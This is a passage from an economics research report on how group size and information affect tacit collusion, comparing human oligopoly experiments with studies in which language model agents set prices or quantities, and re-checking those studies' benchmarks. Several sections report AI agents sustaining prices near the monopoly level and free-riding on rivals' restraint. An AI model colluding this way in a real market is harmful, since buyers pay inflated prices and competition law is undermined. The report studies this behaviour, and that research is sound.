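3. If one firm cheats, the other $n-1$ firms still produce $(n-1)A/2n$ between them. The cheat does best by producing half of what remains of $A$, which is $(n+1)A/4n$. The price is then the same number, so $\pi^D=(n+1)^2A^2/16n^2$.

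Substituting these into the formula and cancelling $(n-1)^2$ gives

$$\delta^*=\frac{(n+1)^2}{(n+1)^2+4n}.$$

The table adds the logit market that most of the language model studies use, with the same method applied to its demand function.

| Critical discount factor | 2 firms | 3 firms | 4 firms | 5 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, identical products | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Quantities, linear demand | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
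| Prices, logit market | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

In the linear Cournot market, cheating raises a firm's profit by 12.5 percent for one round if there are two firms and by 56 percent if there are four. The punishment also gets harsher as the number of firms grows, but not by enough to offset the larger gain from cheating.

This pattern need not hold. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, point to standard oligopoly models in which a larger group needs less patience to collude.

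The thresholds also fit the laboratory results only loosely. Fonseca and Normann's continuation probability of 5/6 is above the threshold for four firms, equal to it for six and below it for eight. Four firms could therefore collude in theory, but their price index was only 0.06. In the markets where groups changed every round, subjects had no lasting rivals to punish or reward, so the trigger strategy could not explain a number effect. Many of the other experiments had a fixed last round, so in theory players who reason backwards from the end would not collude at any group size.

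Even if we treat the critical discount factor as a rough gauge of temptation, it may not help predict profits. When Horstmann compared 23 treatments from different studies, an equivalent measure had almost no correlation with the profit index (0.005).

### More people to trust

Even if no firm would gain by leaving an established cartel, one firm has to start it by raising its price. That firm loses money if a rival doesn't follow, and each additional rival is one more that might not follow. Economists call this doubt about what the others will do "strategic uncertainty".

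*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma to separate strategic uncertainty from temptation. A player earned \$20 in a round if everyone cooperated and \$11 if everyone defected. Someone who cooperated while anyone else defected earned only \$2. Defecting paid \$9 more in the current round than cooperating, whatever the others did. After each round, the game continued with probability 3/4. These payoffs give a critical discount factor of 1/2 for any number of players.

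A player needs more confidence in each partner as the number of partners grows. Cooperating in the opening round costs \$9. If all the others also cooperate, it earns an extra \$9 in each later round, of which there are three on average. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if the chance that everyone else cooperates is at least 1/3. With one partner, that partner must cooperate with a probability of at least 1/3. With three partners who decide independently, each must cooperate with a probability of at least about 0.69, because 0.69 cubed is about 1/3.

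Once subjects had gained experience, 50.3 percent of them cooperated in the opening round in pairs, and only 3.5 percent did in groups of four. Boczoń and colleagues then cut the gain from defecting to \$1 for groups of four, which brings the required confidence in each partner back down to 1/3. Cooperation in later rounds no longer differed significantly from that in pairs. (The calculation was less successful at predicting opening moves.)

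In another variant, people cooperated less in groups of four than in ordinary pairs, even though a group needed only two cooperators to succeed. Since two were enough, each player would rather leave cooperating to the others.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann found a similar decline over a wider range of group sizes. Their subjects could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, in games that ended at random after 60 seconds on average. A player's payoff depended on the share of the others who were cooperating, so the payoffs from full cooperation, full defection, and being the only cooperator or the only defector were the same at every group size. The critical discount factor was therefore the same too. Cooperation fell from 57 percent in pairs to 13 percent in groups of nine.

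The gap between small and large groups widened with experience. From the first seven games to the last seven, cooperation rose by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 in groups of three, but did not improve in larger groups. Groups of four or more rarely or never had everybody cooperating at once.

### Punishment that hits everyone

A firm in an ordinary market punishes a cheat by cutting its own price or expanding its own output. Sonntag and Zizzo (2014), in *Institutional authority and collusion*, point out that this punishment also hurts the firms that kept to the agreement, even when everyone knows who cheated.

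The linear Cournot market with $A=100$ shows how much harder enforcement becomes as the number of firms grows. With two firms, each earns 1,250 by colluding. If one cheats and its rival moves to the Nash quantity in the next round, the cheating firm's profit falls to 1,094. With four firms, cheating raises a firm's profit from 625 to 977. If one of its three rivals then moves to the Nash quantity, the cheating firm still earns 742. At least two rivals must punish it to bring its profit below 625.

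The lone punisher's profit rises from 391 to 475, while the profit of each of the two loyal firms that did nothing falls from 391 to 297. To them, the punishment looks like a second firm cheating, a confusion that can't arise in a market of two because there is no third firm to misread the punishment.

If large markets collude less partly because a firm can't punish one rival without hurting the others, then letting firms punish one rival at a time should help large markets most. *Collusion among many firms* (Roux and Thöni, 2015) tested this in Cournot markets of two, four, six and eight firms. Targeted punishment increased collusion at every size, and among markets with more than two firms, the effect grew with market size. Targeting can't be the whole explanation, because the punishment also increased collusion in two-firm markets, where ordinary punishment already affects only one rival.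 The added punishment may also be more severe or easier to recognise.

### Holding the incentives fixed

When an experimenter adds firms to an ordinary Cournot market, the payoffs change along with the number of people. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2022), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, tried to change only the number of people. They had 360 participants play for 20 rounds in fixed groups. Firm $i$'s price was

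$$p_i=81-q_i-\theta\sum_{j\ne i}q_j,$$

and each unit cost 1 to make. In the "standard" markets, with two or four firms, $\theta$ was 1, as in most earlier experiments. In the "normalised" markets, with two, three or four firms, $\theta$ was $3/(n-1)$.

This makes the last term equal to three times the average output of the other firms, however many there are. A firm that produces 16 earns the same against one rival producing 10 as against three rivals averaging 10. The collusive quantity (10), the Nash quantity (16) and the profits at each were therefore the same for every group size. The critical discount factor also stayed at 0.61, whereas in the standard markets it was 0.53 with two firms and 0.61 with four.

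Hanaki and Masiliūnas also tried to control for salience, the tendency to choose some options because of their position or because they are round numbers. The collusive quantity in a standard four-firm market is 10, which people might choose just because it is round. In the normalised markets, participants could produce only 8 to 24 units, labelled 0 to 16. Half saw the labels in reverse order, with 16 standing for the lowest output.

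The number effect appeared in the standard markets, where average output was 1.02 times the Nash quantity with two firms and 1.30 times with four. In the normalised markets, the ratios were 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 for two, three and four firms, and neither output nor profit differed significantly between group sizes. Isaac and Walker found a similar pattern in 1988 for contributions to a shared fund. People gave less in groups of ten than in groups of four, but not when each contribution brought the same return per person in both.

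Hanaki and Masiliūnas conclude that collusion usually falls as the number of firms grows because of incentives or salience, rather than the number of firms itself. Their four-firm markets suggest that salience mattered more. The standard and normalised versions had the same payoff formula and the same critical discount factor, and differed mainly in the range of permitted quantities and their labels. Yet output was 30 percent above Nash in the standard version and almost exactly Nash in the normalised one.

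Ordinary mistakes can explain this. Hanaki and Masiliūnas used a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which people choose better-paying options more often but sometimes err. Participants in the standard markets could choose any quantity from 0 to 50. With four firms the Nash quantity is 16, which leaves far more room to err upwards than downwards. With two firms it is about 27, near the middle, so the errors roughly cancel. The model predicted average output of 1.29 times Nash with four firms and 1.00 with two, very close to what people did. (Its one free parameter, for how precisely people respond to payoffs, was close to the value that best fits these data.)

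Mistakes could also explain why Dufwenberg and Gneezy found less collusion in larger groups even when rivals changed. When the lowest price takes the whole market, a single low price leaves every other firm with nothing. If each rival prices high 80 percent of the time, a firm that prices high avoids being undercut 80 percent of the time with one rival, but only 51 percent of the time with three. Pricing low is then the better choice in a larger group, even for a firm that ignores future rounds.

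### How far the result generalises

The main weakness of the normalised markets is that they had hardly any collusion for a larger group size to reduce. Average output was close to Nash at every group size, including two. The standard pairs didn't collude on average either, so the number effect in this experiment came from four-firm markets producing too much. In the Huck experiment, by contrast, pairs covered 40 percent of the distance to the monopoly price.

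Martínez-Martínez and Normann also held the critical discount factor constant, but their pairs cooperated more than half the time, and group size had a large effect. Their games also had no fixed end and offered only two actions, whereas Hanaki and Masiliūnas's participants had 17. When Martínez-Martínez and Normann let subjects choose intermediate levels of cooperation, cooperation fell sharply. Twenty rounds may also be too few to show an effect of group size. In Cournot markets of 1,200 rounds, pairs eventually become fairly collusive, but groups of four don't.

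The two results are therefore compatible. Mistakes and a lopsided range of choices can produce a number effect when nobody is colluding, and larger groups find it harder to collude when collusion is possible, even if the temptation is the same.

The normalised markets show some sign of this too. Participants chose quantities closer to the collusive level than to the Nash level in 5.8 of 20 rounds with two firms, 4.1 with three and 3.0 with four. Some pairs may have been colluding, but pairs also chose very competitive quantities more often. Hanaki and Masiliūnas suggest instead that one rival's output varies more from round to round than the average output of three, so a player who reacts to the last round will choose extreme quantities more often when facing a single rival.

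It's also unclear what the result implies for mergers. To keep incentives equal with two firms, $\theta$ had to be 3, meaning a rival's extra unit lowers a firm's price three times as much as its own extra unit does. Real mergers don't change demand this way. If four firms become two and the temptation to cheat falls, buyers may pay more even if the number of firms has no effect of its own. Hanaki and Masiliūnas studied only tacit collusion, and Fonseca and Normann found that communication between firms raises profits at every group size.

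### Predictions for a new kind of player

If the temptation to cheat is the cause, the effect of adding firms depends on how patient the players are. Players who follow the trigger strategy with a discount factor of 0.95 could sustain the monopoly price with up to 20 firms selling identical products, and with more than 70 in the linear Cournot market, so going from two firms to five should make no difference for such players. Less calculating players might still cheat more often when cheating is more profitable. In that case, the number effect should disappear when an experimenter holds the payoffs constant.

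Strategic uncertainty depends on what a player believes about the others. A player who sees three rivals as three separate risks should be much more cautious than a player with one rival. If the player instead expects all the rivals to make the same choice, Boczoń and colleagues calculate that the required confidence is 1/3 however many rivals there are, so group size should have no effect. Their human subjects did not behave this way, but copies of a single program might if they knew they were copies and expected each other to act alike.

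Only players who punish face the problem of punishing one firm without hurting the rest. These players should collude less in larger groups, but the drop should be smaller if they can target the firm that cheated.

Mistakes should matter less for players who rarely make them. If players are easily swayed by how the options look, the range and labels of those options could matter more than the number of rivals, as they did for Hanaki and Masiliūnas's participants. Reversing the labels changed output by about 9 percent of the Nash quantity. Going from two firms to four changed it by only about 2 percent, which could be due to chance.

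## Does a larger group also weaken collusion among language model agents?

The most direct test comes from Keppo and colleagues, who put two, three, four or five copies of their patient DeepSeek agent into the logit market, with ten runs for each group size. Prices averaged 1.80 with two agents, 2.00 with three, 1.63 with four and 1.51 with five. They conclude that adding competitors breaks up collusion among language models, as it does among people. (Calvano and colleagues had already found a number effect among Q-learning programs.)

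These prices support the conclusion less well than they seem to, though it may still be right. Keppo and colleagues compare all four averages with 1.47, the Nash price for two firms. The Nash price falls as more firms enter, so this comparison makes the larger groups look more competitive than they were.

### The same prices with the right benchmarks

Suppose $n$ firms all charge the same price $p$. Each then sells to a share $q$ of buyers, and the two benchmark prices solve these equations:

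$$q=\frac{e^{(a-p)/\mu}}{n\,e^{(a-p)/\mu}+1},\qquad p^N-c=\frac{\mu}{1-q},\qquad p^M-c=\frac{\mu}{1-nq}.$$

With two firms, these conditions give a Nash price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Adding firms widens the gap between the two. Each firm serves a smaller share of buyers, so the Nash markup shrinks towards $\mu$, or 0.25. The monopoly price rises because buyers with more products to choose from are less likely to leave the market at any given price.

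The table's average prices, convergence times and percentages above 1.47 come from Keppo and colleagues. The other columns were calculated for this report.

| Agents | Average price | Rounds to converge | Nash price | Monopoly price | Above 1.47 | Above own Nash price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 195 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 208 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
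| 4 | 1.63 | 542 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 11% | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 (lowest price) | never | 1.31 | 2.10 | 3% | 15% | 0.26 |

The two-firm index is 0.73 here and 0.72 earlier because this calculation uses the unrounded price of 1.801. Lee computed the four-firm benchmarks independently and got the same values.

The correction matters most for five agents. Their Nash price is 1.31, which is 11 percent below the benchmark that Keppo and colleagues use. A price 3 percent above that benchmark therefore looks close to the Nash price but is 15 percent above it.

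Relative to their own Nash price, four agents overcharged buyers by about as much as two did. The price index still falls from 0.73 to 0.42 because a four-firm cartel has more room to raise prices. The monopoly price is 31 percent above the Nash price with two firms and 54 percent above it with four. Four agents therefore captured a smaller share of the markup a cartel could charge, but their buyers were no better protected from overcharging.

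The group sizes rank in the same order on the profit index as on the price index. If every firm charged the average price in the table, the profit index would be 0.91 with two agents, 1.00 with three, 0.57 with four and 0.36 with five.

With four firms, the agents' price index is almost the same as people's in Horstmann's price-setting markets (0.43). With three firms, the agents' index is far higher than people's. It is also higher than the agents' index with two firms, a pattern that appeared in none of the human experiments in the previous section.

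### Convergence is harder with more firms

Keppo and colleagues also use convergence times as evidence. None of the five-agent runs converged within 1,000 rounds, so they say that collusion failed to emerge.

A run counts as converged when every pair of firms' prices stays within 5 percent for 100 rounds in a row. Two firms form one pair and five firms form ten, so the rule is harder to satisfy in a larger market, even if each agent behaves as it would in a smaller one.

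For example, suppose each agent independently deviates in one round in 200. A given stretch of 100 rounds would pass the test 37 percent of the time with two firms and 8 percent with five. On average, the market would converge after about 170 rounds with two firms, 230 with three, 320 with four and 450 with five. These deviations could explain part of the delay that Keppo and colleagues observed. They couldn't easily explain why all ten five-agent runs failed to converge, since at this rate most would converge before round 1,000.

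Price convergence is a poor sign of collusion, since the myopic pair converged faster than the patient one. Five firms could also all charge well above the Nash price without their prices ever converging.

Because no five-agent run converged, 1.51 is an average of the lowest final prices. The average price across all five agents must have been higher, but Keppo and colleagues don't say by how much. If the other four agents charged 10 percent more than the cheapest one, the average would be about 1.64 and the price index 0.41, almost the same as with four agents.

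The comparison also mixes group size with run length, because a run stops when it converges. Typical prices for two agents come from around round 195, for four agents from around round 542, and for five from round 1,000. If prices drift downwards over time, larger groups will look more competitive partly because their markets ran for longer. Running every market for the same number of rounds, as Lee did with four firms, would avoid this.

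### Why did three agents charge exactly 2.00?

Three agents charged an average of 2.000, exactly the monopoly price for three firms in this market, with a standard deviation of 0.018 across runs. At a price of 2, the exponent $(a-p)/\mu$ is zero, so the exponential term equals 1 and the monopoly markup is $0.25\times(1+3)=1$.

The agents may have learned that 2.00 earned the most, or they may have chosen it because it is a round number or twice the unit cost. Some of Tran and Yu's models also charged twice the unit cost, without enforcing that price. One of the three agents wrote that 2.00 "aligns with competitors' pricing strategies", which would be true however the group reached that price.

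Anchoring alone can't explain the result either, because 2.00 is also a round number and twice the cost in the two-firm and four-firm markets, where the agents settled on other prices. The agents in the three-firm market may have happened to try this convenient number early, found it profitable and kept it.

A small change to the market could distinguish between the explanations. If product quality and cost were both raised by 0.10, the monopoly price would be 2.10 and twice the cost would be 2.20, but the nearest round number would still be 2.00. Until someone runs such a test, the three-agent result is weak evidence that a third firm makes collusion easier.

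### Possible causes of the fall

Prices fell by 0.37 from three agents to four, which is too large a drop to be noise because the standard deviation across runs was below 0.02 in both conditions. A single fixed price or markup can't explain the drop either, because cost was the same at every group size.

A bigger temptation to cheat does not convincingly explain the weaker collusion, because the discount factor given in the prompt (0.95) is well above the critical level even for five firms (0.62). Agents that calculate less carefully might still respond to the larger one-round gain from cheating.

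Keppo and colleagues favour strategic uncertainty as the explanation, based on the agents' written reasoning, which they describe as confident with three sellers, exploratory with four and defensive with five. This is plausible, but the examples come from individual runs and don't distinguish the groups very clearly. One seller in a five-agent market wrote that undercutting could lead to a price war, and the patient pairs wrote much the same while charging 1.80.

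The prompt suggests two other explanations:

- It states the number of sellers. A model that has read economics textbooks may associate more sellers with lower prices and act accordingly, without working out what its rivals will do.
- It includes up to 100 rounds of history. An agent with one rival sees up to 100 rival prices, while an agent with four rivals sees up to 400. A fairly small model may make more mistakes with the longer record, and mistakes by one agent can disturb everyone else's pricing.

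An experimenter could misreport the number of sellers to test whether the stated number itself affects collusion. To test whether the amount of price data affects it, the experimenter could shorten the history for larger groups so that every agent sees the same number of prices.

The study also ran its myopic control only with two firms, not with three, four or five, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 15 or 23 percent comes from patience and how much from agents failing to find the competitive price in a more crowded market.

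### Two firms against three in other models

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested a wider range of models, running nine in a two-firm logit market and eight of those in a three-firm version, for 300 rounds per run. Their agents have much less information than Keppo and colleagues' agents. Each round, an agent sees only the previous round's prices and its own total profit so far, and it keeps no notes.

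They measured collusion with the profit index. Four models scored above zero with two firms, and all four scored roughly half as much or less with three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.98 to 0.36, GPT-5 from 0.56 to 0.27, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 0.37 to 0.19, and the small open model Mistral 7B from 0.18 to 0.10. Adding a third firm thus appears to clearly weaken collusion, the opposite of what Keppo and colleagues found between two and three firms.

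However, the two-firm scores may be too high. Lee and Park's appendix gives a Nash profit of 0.183 and a monopoly profit of 0.316 per firm, but the demand formula they describe gives 0.223 and 0.337. If they used the appendix figures, two firms earning exactly the Nash profit would score 0.30 instead of 0. An error of this kind could also explain why Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.04 with one of the two prompts, since no market can score above 1 if the monopoly benchmark is right.

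The three-firm benchmarks in the appendix are nearly correct, so an error in the two-firm benchmarks would exaggerate the fall. The next table shows the results recalculated with the correct benchmarks, assuming Lee and Park used the appendix figures for both market sizes. The recalculated columns are again this report's own.

| Model | Reported, 2 firms | Reported, 3 firms | Recalculated, 2 firms | Recalculated, 3 firms |
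|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | −0.14 | 0.11 |

On these assumptions, only Sonnet 4.5 colludes clearly less with a third firm. GPT-5 hardly changes, and the other two models collude more. A benchmark error could therefore have produced most of the number effect, but the recalculation can't rule the effect out because it depends on a guess about which benchmarks Lee and Park used.

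The three-firm results are also very noisy, with only three runs per prompt for each model. With the prompt that stresses long-run profit, Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.69. In one run it settled near the monopoly price within 20 rounds and stayed there, so the other two must have averaged about 0.1. This would fit the idea that a third firm makes agents less likely to coordinate at all, rather than lowering the price they coordinate on, but three runs are too few to establish this.

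For Haiku 4.5, the effect of adding a third firm depended on the prompt. With the long-run profit prompt, its reported score fell from 0.72 to 0.02. With a prompt that adds a reminder that lower prices may attract customers, the score rose from 0.02 to 0.35. An experiment that used only one of these prompts would have found a large effect of group size and missed the opposite effect under the other prompt.

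The remaining models, all open, earned less than the Nash profit in both markets. Most of them scored closer to zero with three firms, and Lee and Park interpret the change in two of them as less destructive competition. But firms that sell at cost, and so earn nothing, have a profit index of about −1.9 with two firms and −0.9 with three, using the correct benchmarks. A model could therefore price at cost in both markets and still seem to compete less fiercely in the larger one.

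The agent's design can matter more than the number of firms. In a separate experiment by Lee, four copies of Haiku 4.5 captured 79 percent of the monopoly rent, compared with about 19 percent for three copies in Lee and Park's experiment. Lee's agents can consult 20 rounds of history and their own notes. Nobody has varied memory and group size together, so it isn't clear whether the extra memory made the difference.

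### Five and six unequal firms

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) ran GPT-4 agents for 300 rounds in quantity-setting markets of two equal firms, five unequal firms and six unequal firms. Each agent chose how much to produce and how much to invest in reducing its costs. It saw the market's total output but not what each rival produced.

Larger groups tended to set prices closer to the Nash equilibrium price, which competitive firms would charge, but still above it. In the last 50 rounds, two-firm prices averaged between 10 percent and more than 80 percent above Nash across nine runs. With five firms, prices were 12 to 32 percent above Nash in three runs, and with six they were about 8 to 20 percent above.

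The two-firm and five-firm markets differ in more than the number of firms. The two firms have equal market shares at the Nash benchmark, whereas the five have shares of 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 percent. Deshpande and Jacobson also set costs separately for each market so that the Nash price is always 1, which gives each of the two firms a unit cost of 0.50 and the five firms unit costs between 0.65 and 0.95.

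We can't put these results on the price index either, because the market has no finite monopoly price. Buyers always spend the same total amount, so halving total output doubles the price. A cartel's revenue is therefore the same whatever it produces, and it saves money by producing less, so it would always gain by cutting output. In the logit markets, four agents looked as collusive as two by one measure and much less so by another. Here we have only the percentage above Nash, which may not reflect how much of the possible gain from collusion the firms achieved.

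In the five-firm market, the four larger firms produced less than their Nash quantities. The smallest firm produced more than its Nash quantity and earned more than twice its Nash profit, free-riding on the high price that the others maintained.

Under Deshpande and Jacobson's cost and demand figures, the smallest firm sells 50 units at the Nash benchmark and the largest sells 350.

1. Suppose all the smallest firm's rivals cut their output by 20 percent. The price rises, and the smallest firm's most profitable response is to expand from 50 units to about 134.
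2. Suppose instead that all the largest firm's rivals cut their output by 20 percent. The largest firm's most profitable response is to expand from 350 units to about 374.

The smallest firm starts with a margin of only 0.05 per unit, so even a modest rise in price makes each sale far more profitable. Because the firm is so small, its extra output lowers the price only a little, whereas expansion by the largest firm lowers the price on hundreds of units it already sells. A market with many firms of different sizes can therefore have high prices as long as the larger firms cooperate, even if some smaller ones don't.

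Deshpande and Jacobson tested this by replacing the largest firms with programs that always choose the most profitable response to last round's output. In the six-firm market, replacing one firm brought the average price to within 5 percent of the Nash level, and replacing two brought it to that level. The number of firms stayed at six, so the behaviour of one or two large firms had a big effect on price by itself.

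Deshpande and Jacobson argue that GPT-4's high prices are deliberate. GPT-4 reached the Nash quantity in all three runs against a rival that always played it, and in all three against a rival that always chose its best response. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the competitive outcome in a two-firm market. It doesn't show that the agents would punish a rival for expanding, since Deshpande and Jacobson never forced a firm to expand. The smallest firm's large profits suggest that any punishment it faced was too weak to stop it, and the other firms could not see directly which firm was overproducing.

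### Groups of 64 and more

Experiments with much larger groups use simpler games than pricing. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied social dilemmas, in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if enough players cooperate. A cartel is a social dilemma from the firms' point of view, with restraint as the cooperative choice. (Buyers would prefer the firms to be selfish.)

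To make large groups practical to run, Willis and colleagues had each model describe a strategy in words and then write it as a program. The programs played 20 rounds without further calls to the model. Each program received the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round, but not their identities. The researchers prompted the models for selfish play in half the strategies and for play that benefits the group in the other half. The three models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini.

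They then simulated 512 users. Each user chose a model and one of the two attitudes, and tended to copy users with better results. After 2,000 generations of copying, groups of 64 did far worse than groups of four. The table shows their welfare on a scale from 0 (the worst possible total) to 100 (the best).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for a public good | 65 | 4 |
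| Preventing a shared disaster | 57 | 23 |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91 | 15 |

This apparently strong number effect coincides with a change in incentives. In the public good game, the group's contributions are doubled and shared equally, so a player who contributes one unit gets back half a unit in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. The net loss from contributing almost doubles, from 0.50 to 0.97. As with Isaac and Walker's human subjects, the lower individual return could explain the fall without any effect of group size itself.

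Copying also spreads cooperation less easily in large groups, regardless of how the agents reason. If half the users are cooperative, about one in 16 random groups of four will consist entirely of cooperative users. These groups do well, so other users copy them. A random group of 64 will practically never be all cooperative, so selfish users nearly always have someone to exploit.

A second analysis by Willis and colleagues avoids the copying by fixing the mix of attitudes. The effect of group size then depended on the model. When harvesting a shared resource, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four even when all were selfish, but in groups of 64 they reached only about half the best possible welfare even when all were cooperative. Cooperative strategies from Claude and GPT did well at every size, including groups of 256.

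The selfish strategies are the closest comparison for collusion, since pricing agents are told to maximise their own profit. Selfish majorities did worse in larger groups in several of the games, which fits the idea that large cartels are hard to sustain. But the strategies are programs fixed before the game, so they can't try a price, see rivals follow and revise their plan, as pricing agents do. The players also have only two options, so they can't choose a milder form of restraint.

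Researchers can study much larger populations in a game where no agent has a reason to cheat. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which agents meet in random pairs and each picks one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, and over time the whole population usually settles on one word.

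Flint and colleagues measured how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, and then simulated populations using those probabilities. This let them study far larger groups than was practical with direct calls to a model. They tested eleven pairs of words with four models.

In small groups, early luck largely decides which word wins. As groups grow, luck averages out and the model's tendencies increasingly determine the result. For one pair of words, the word that GPT-4o populations favoured won 60 percent of the time with three agents, 72 percent with ten, 98 percent with 100 and almost always with 1,000. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

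We can't infer from these results whether a large group would sustain a high price. Agents always benefit from matching their partner's word, so they have no reason to undercut and there is nothing to punish. They also interact in pairs, whereas each firm in a pricing market competes with all the others at once.

The results do bear on how colluding firms first settle on one price among the many they could sustain. If copies of one model share a tendency towards certain prices, a larger group might settle more predictably on the same price, whether high or low. In human groups, by contrast, each extra person usually adds doubt about what the group will do. Nobody has tested whether larger groups of model copies are more predictable in a market where they can undercut each other.

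Flint and colleagues warn against assuming, without testing, that group size has a negligible effect on collusion. In their own game, size sometimes had an abrupt effect. With one pair of words, a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred the first word, but populations of six or more tended to settle on the second, a reversal that a test with only two agents would have missed.

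## What changes when firms can see more of what their rivals do?

An experimenter decides how much each firm sees of its rivals. A firm might see every rival's price and profit, an industry average, or only its own results. Economists have made opposite predictions about which leads to more collusion.

George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret price cuts are the greatest obstacle to a cartel. Rivals can't punish a cut they don't see, so more information about individual firms should help firms collude. Fernando Vega-Redondo argued in 1997 that a firm that sees its rivals' quantities and profits may copy the most profitable one, which pushes prices down and should therefore help buyers.

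Competition authorities have disagreed too, as Huck, Normann and Oechssler recount in *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition* (2000). The European Commission accepted the publication of industry totals but objected to figures that reveal what individual firms did. The Danish authority wanted more transparency, and in October 1993 it began publishing the transaction prices of individual concrete producers. Prices then rose by 15 to 20 percent. This fits Stigler's argument, although we can't rule out other causes from a single industry.

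### Why a hidden price cut is more tempting

The trigger strategy assumes that rivals always notice a price cut. Keppo and colleagues drop this assumption in a model with two sellers. Suppose a firm's rival notices a cut with probability $r$ and otherwise keeps charging the collusive price. Once it notices, both firms charge the Nash price in every later round. As before, $\pi^C$, $\pi^D$ and $\pi^N$ are the profits from colluding, cheating and Nash pricing.

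A firm that cheats once earns $\pi^D$ in that round. From then on it earns $\pi^N$ if its rival noticed and $\pi^C$ if not. Colluding is at least as good when

$$\frac{\pi^C}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;\pi^D+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\Big[r\,\pi^N+(1-r)\,\pi^C\Big].$$

Multiplying by $1-\delta$ and rearranging gives

$$\delta\,r\,(\pi^C-\pi^N)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)(\pi^D-\pi^C),$$

which compares the expected loss from punishment with the gain from cheating. Solving for $\delta$ gives the critical discount factor:

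$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{\pi^D-\pi^C}{(\pi^D-\pi^C)+r\,(\pi^C-\pi^N)}.$$

The threshold is the same for a firm that plans to keep cheating until its rival notices. If the rival always notices, the formula reduces to the earlier one. If the rival never notices, the threshold is 1, so no firm is patient enough to collude.

| Chance that the rival notices a cut | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
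| Two firms, quantities, linear demand | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Two firms, prices, logit market | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

Very patient firms can collude even if they miss most of their rivals' price cuts. With a discount factor of 0.95, two firms in the logit market could sustain the monopoly price even if each noticed only one in 25 of the other's cuts. So if hiding prices has a large effect on patient agents, the weaker threat of punishment is probably not the whole reason.

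The $r$ in a firm's threshold is the chance that its rival notices it cheating. If firm A sees firm B's prices but B doesn't see A's, only A can cheat unnoticed.

The formula also assumes that a firm never wrongly suspects its rival of cheating. Edward Green and Robert Porter dropped this assumption in a 1984 model where firms see only the market price, which falls both when a rival cheats and when demand is weak. Firms have to respond to low prices to deter cheating, so weak demand sometimes sets off a price war even when every firm has kept to the agreement.

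### Why visible profits invite copying

In a market where all firms sell the same product at one price, the firm that sells most also earns most, as long as the price is above cost. A firm that copies its most successful rival will therefore expand. Take the earlier Cournot example, with two firms, no costs and a price of 100 minus total output:

1. Both firms sell 25 units and earn 1,250.
2. One expands to 37.5 units. It earns 1,406 and its rival earns 938.
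3. The rival copies it. Both now earn 938.
4. One tries 45 units, perhaps by mistake. It earns 788 and its rival earns 656.
5. The rival copies it again. Both now earn 450.

This continues until the price equals cost. The copier sees that the larger firm is doing better but overlooks that its own expansion will lower the price for both. Huck and colleagues show that firms trying to beat their rivals' profits, instead of maximising their own, would reach the same outcome.

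Firms may also reach high prices without observing each other. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1998), in *Through Trial & Error to Collusion*, studied firms that change their output by one unit at a time and keep moving in the same direction while their profit rises. They show that this process converges to a collusive outcome. In the simplest case, two firms move together. If both cut output from 33 units to 32 in the market above, each firm's profit rises from 1,122 to 1,152, so both cut again. They turn back only after passing 25, the collusive quantity.

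*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) cites several studies suggesting that real pricing software could similarly benefit from ignoring rivals' prices. For example, when two sellers raise their prices together, neither loses many customers to the other, so a seller that ignores its rival's price may conclude that buyers hardly care about price, and charge more.

### People copy successful rivals when they can

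Huck and colleagues tested how information affected 96 subjects in fixed markets of four firms with somewhat different products. Firms set quantities in some markets and prices in others, and every market ran for 40 rounds. All subjects knew the demand and cost conditions and had a calculator that could find the most profitable response to any average choice by their rivals. In the "basic" markets, each subject learned only the average quantity or price of the other three firms. In the "extra" markets, each also saw every rival's individual choice and profit.

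The table shows average prices over the last 20 rounds, beside the prices that different theories predict. The collusive price was 151 in every market.

| Firms choose | Nash price | Price if firms imitate | Basic information | Extra information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 76.5 | 31.8 | 76.3 | 52.2 |
| Prices | 39.3 | 31.8 | 45.2 | 41.3 |

In the quantity-setting markets, seeing individual rivals made people much more competitive. The price index fell from 0.00 to −0.33, and every group with this information produced more than every group without it. When people had the information, half of their choices were within 10 percent of the previous round's most profitable quantity, while only a third were that close to the best response to the rivals' average.

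In the price-setting markets, the small difference was not statistically significant. Huck and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to copy a lower price because it obviously earns less per unit, whereas the harm from copying a larger quantity is less obvious. Imitation would also be much harder to detect in the price-setting markets, because it would bring the price only 7 below Nash, compared with 45 below in the quantity-setting markets.

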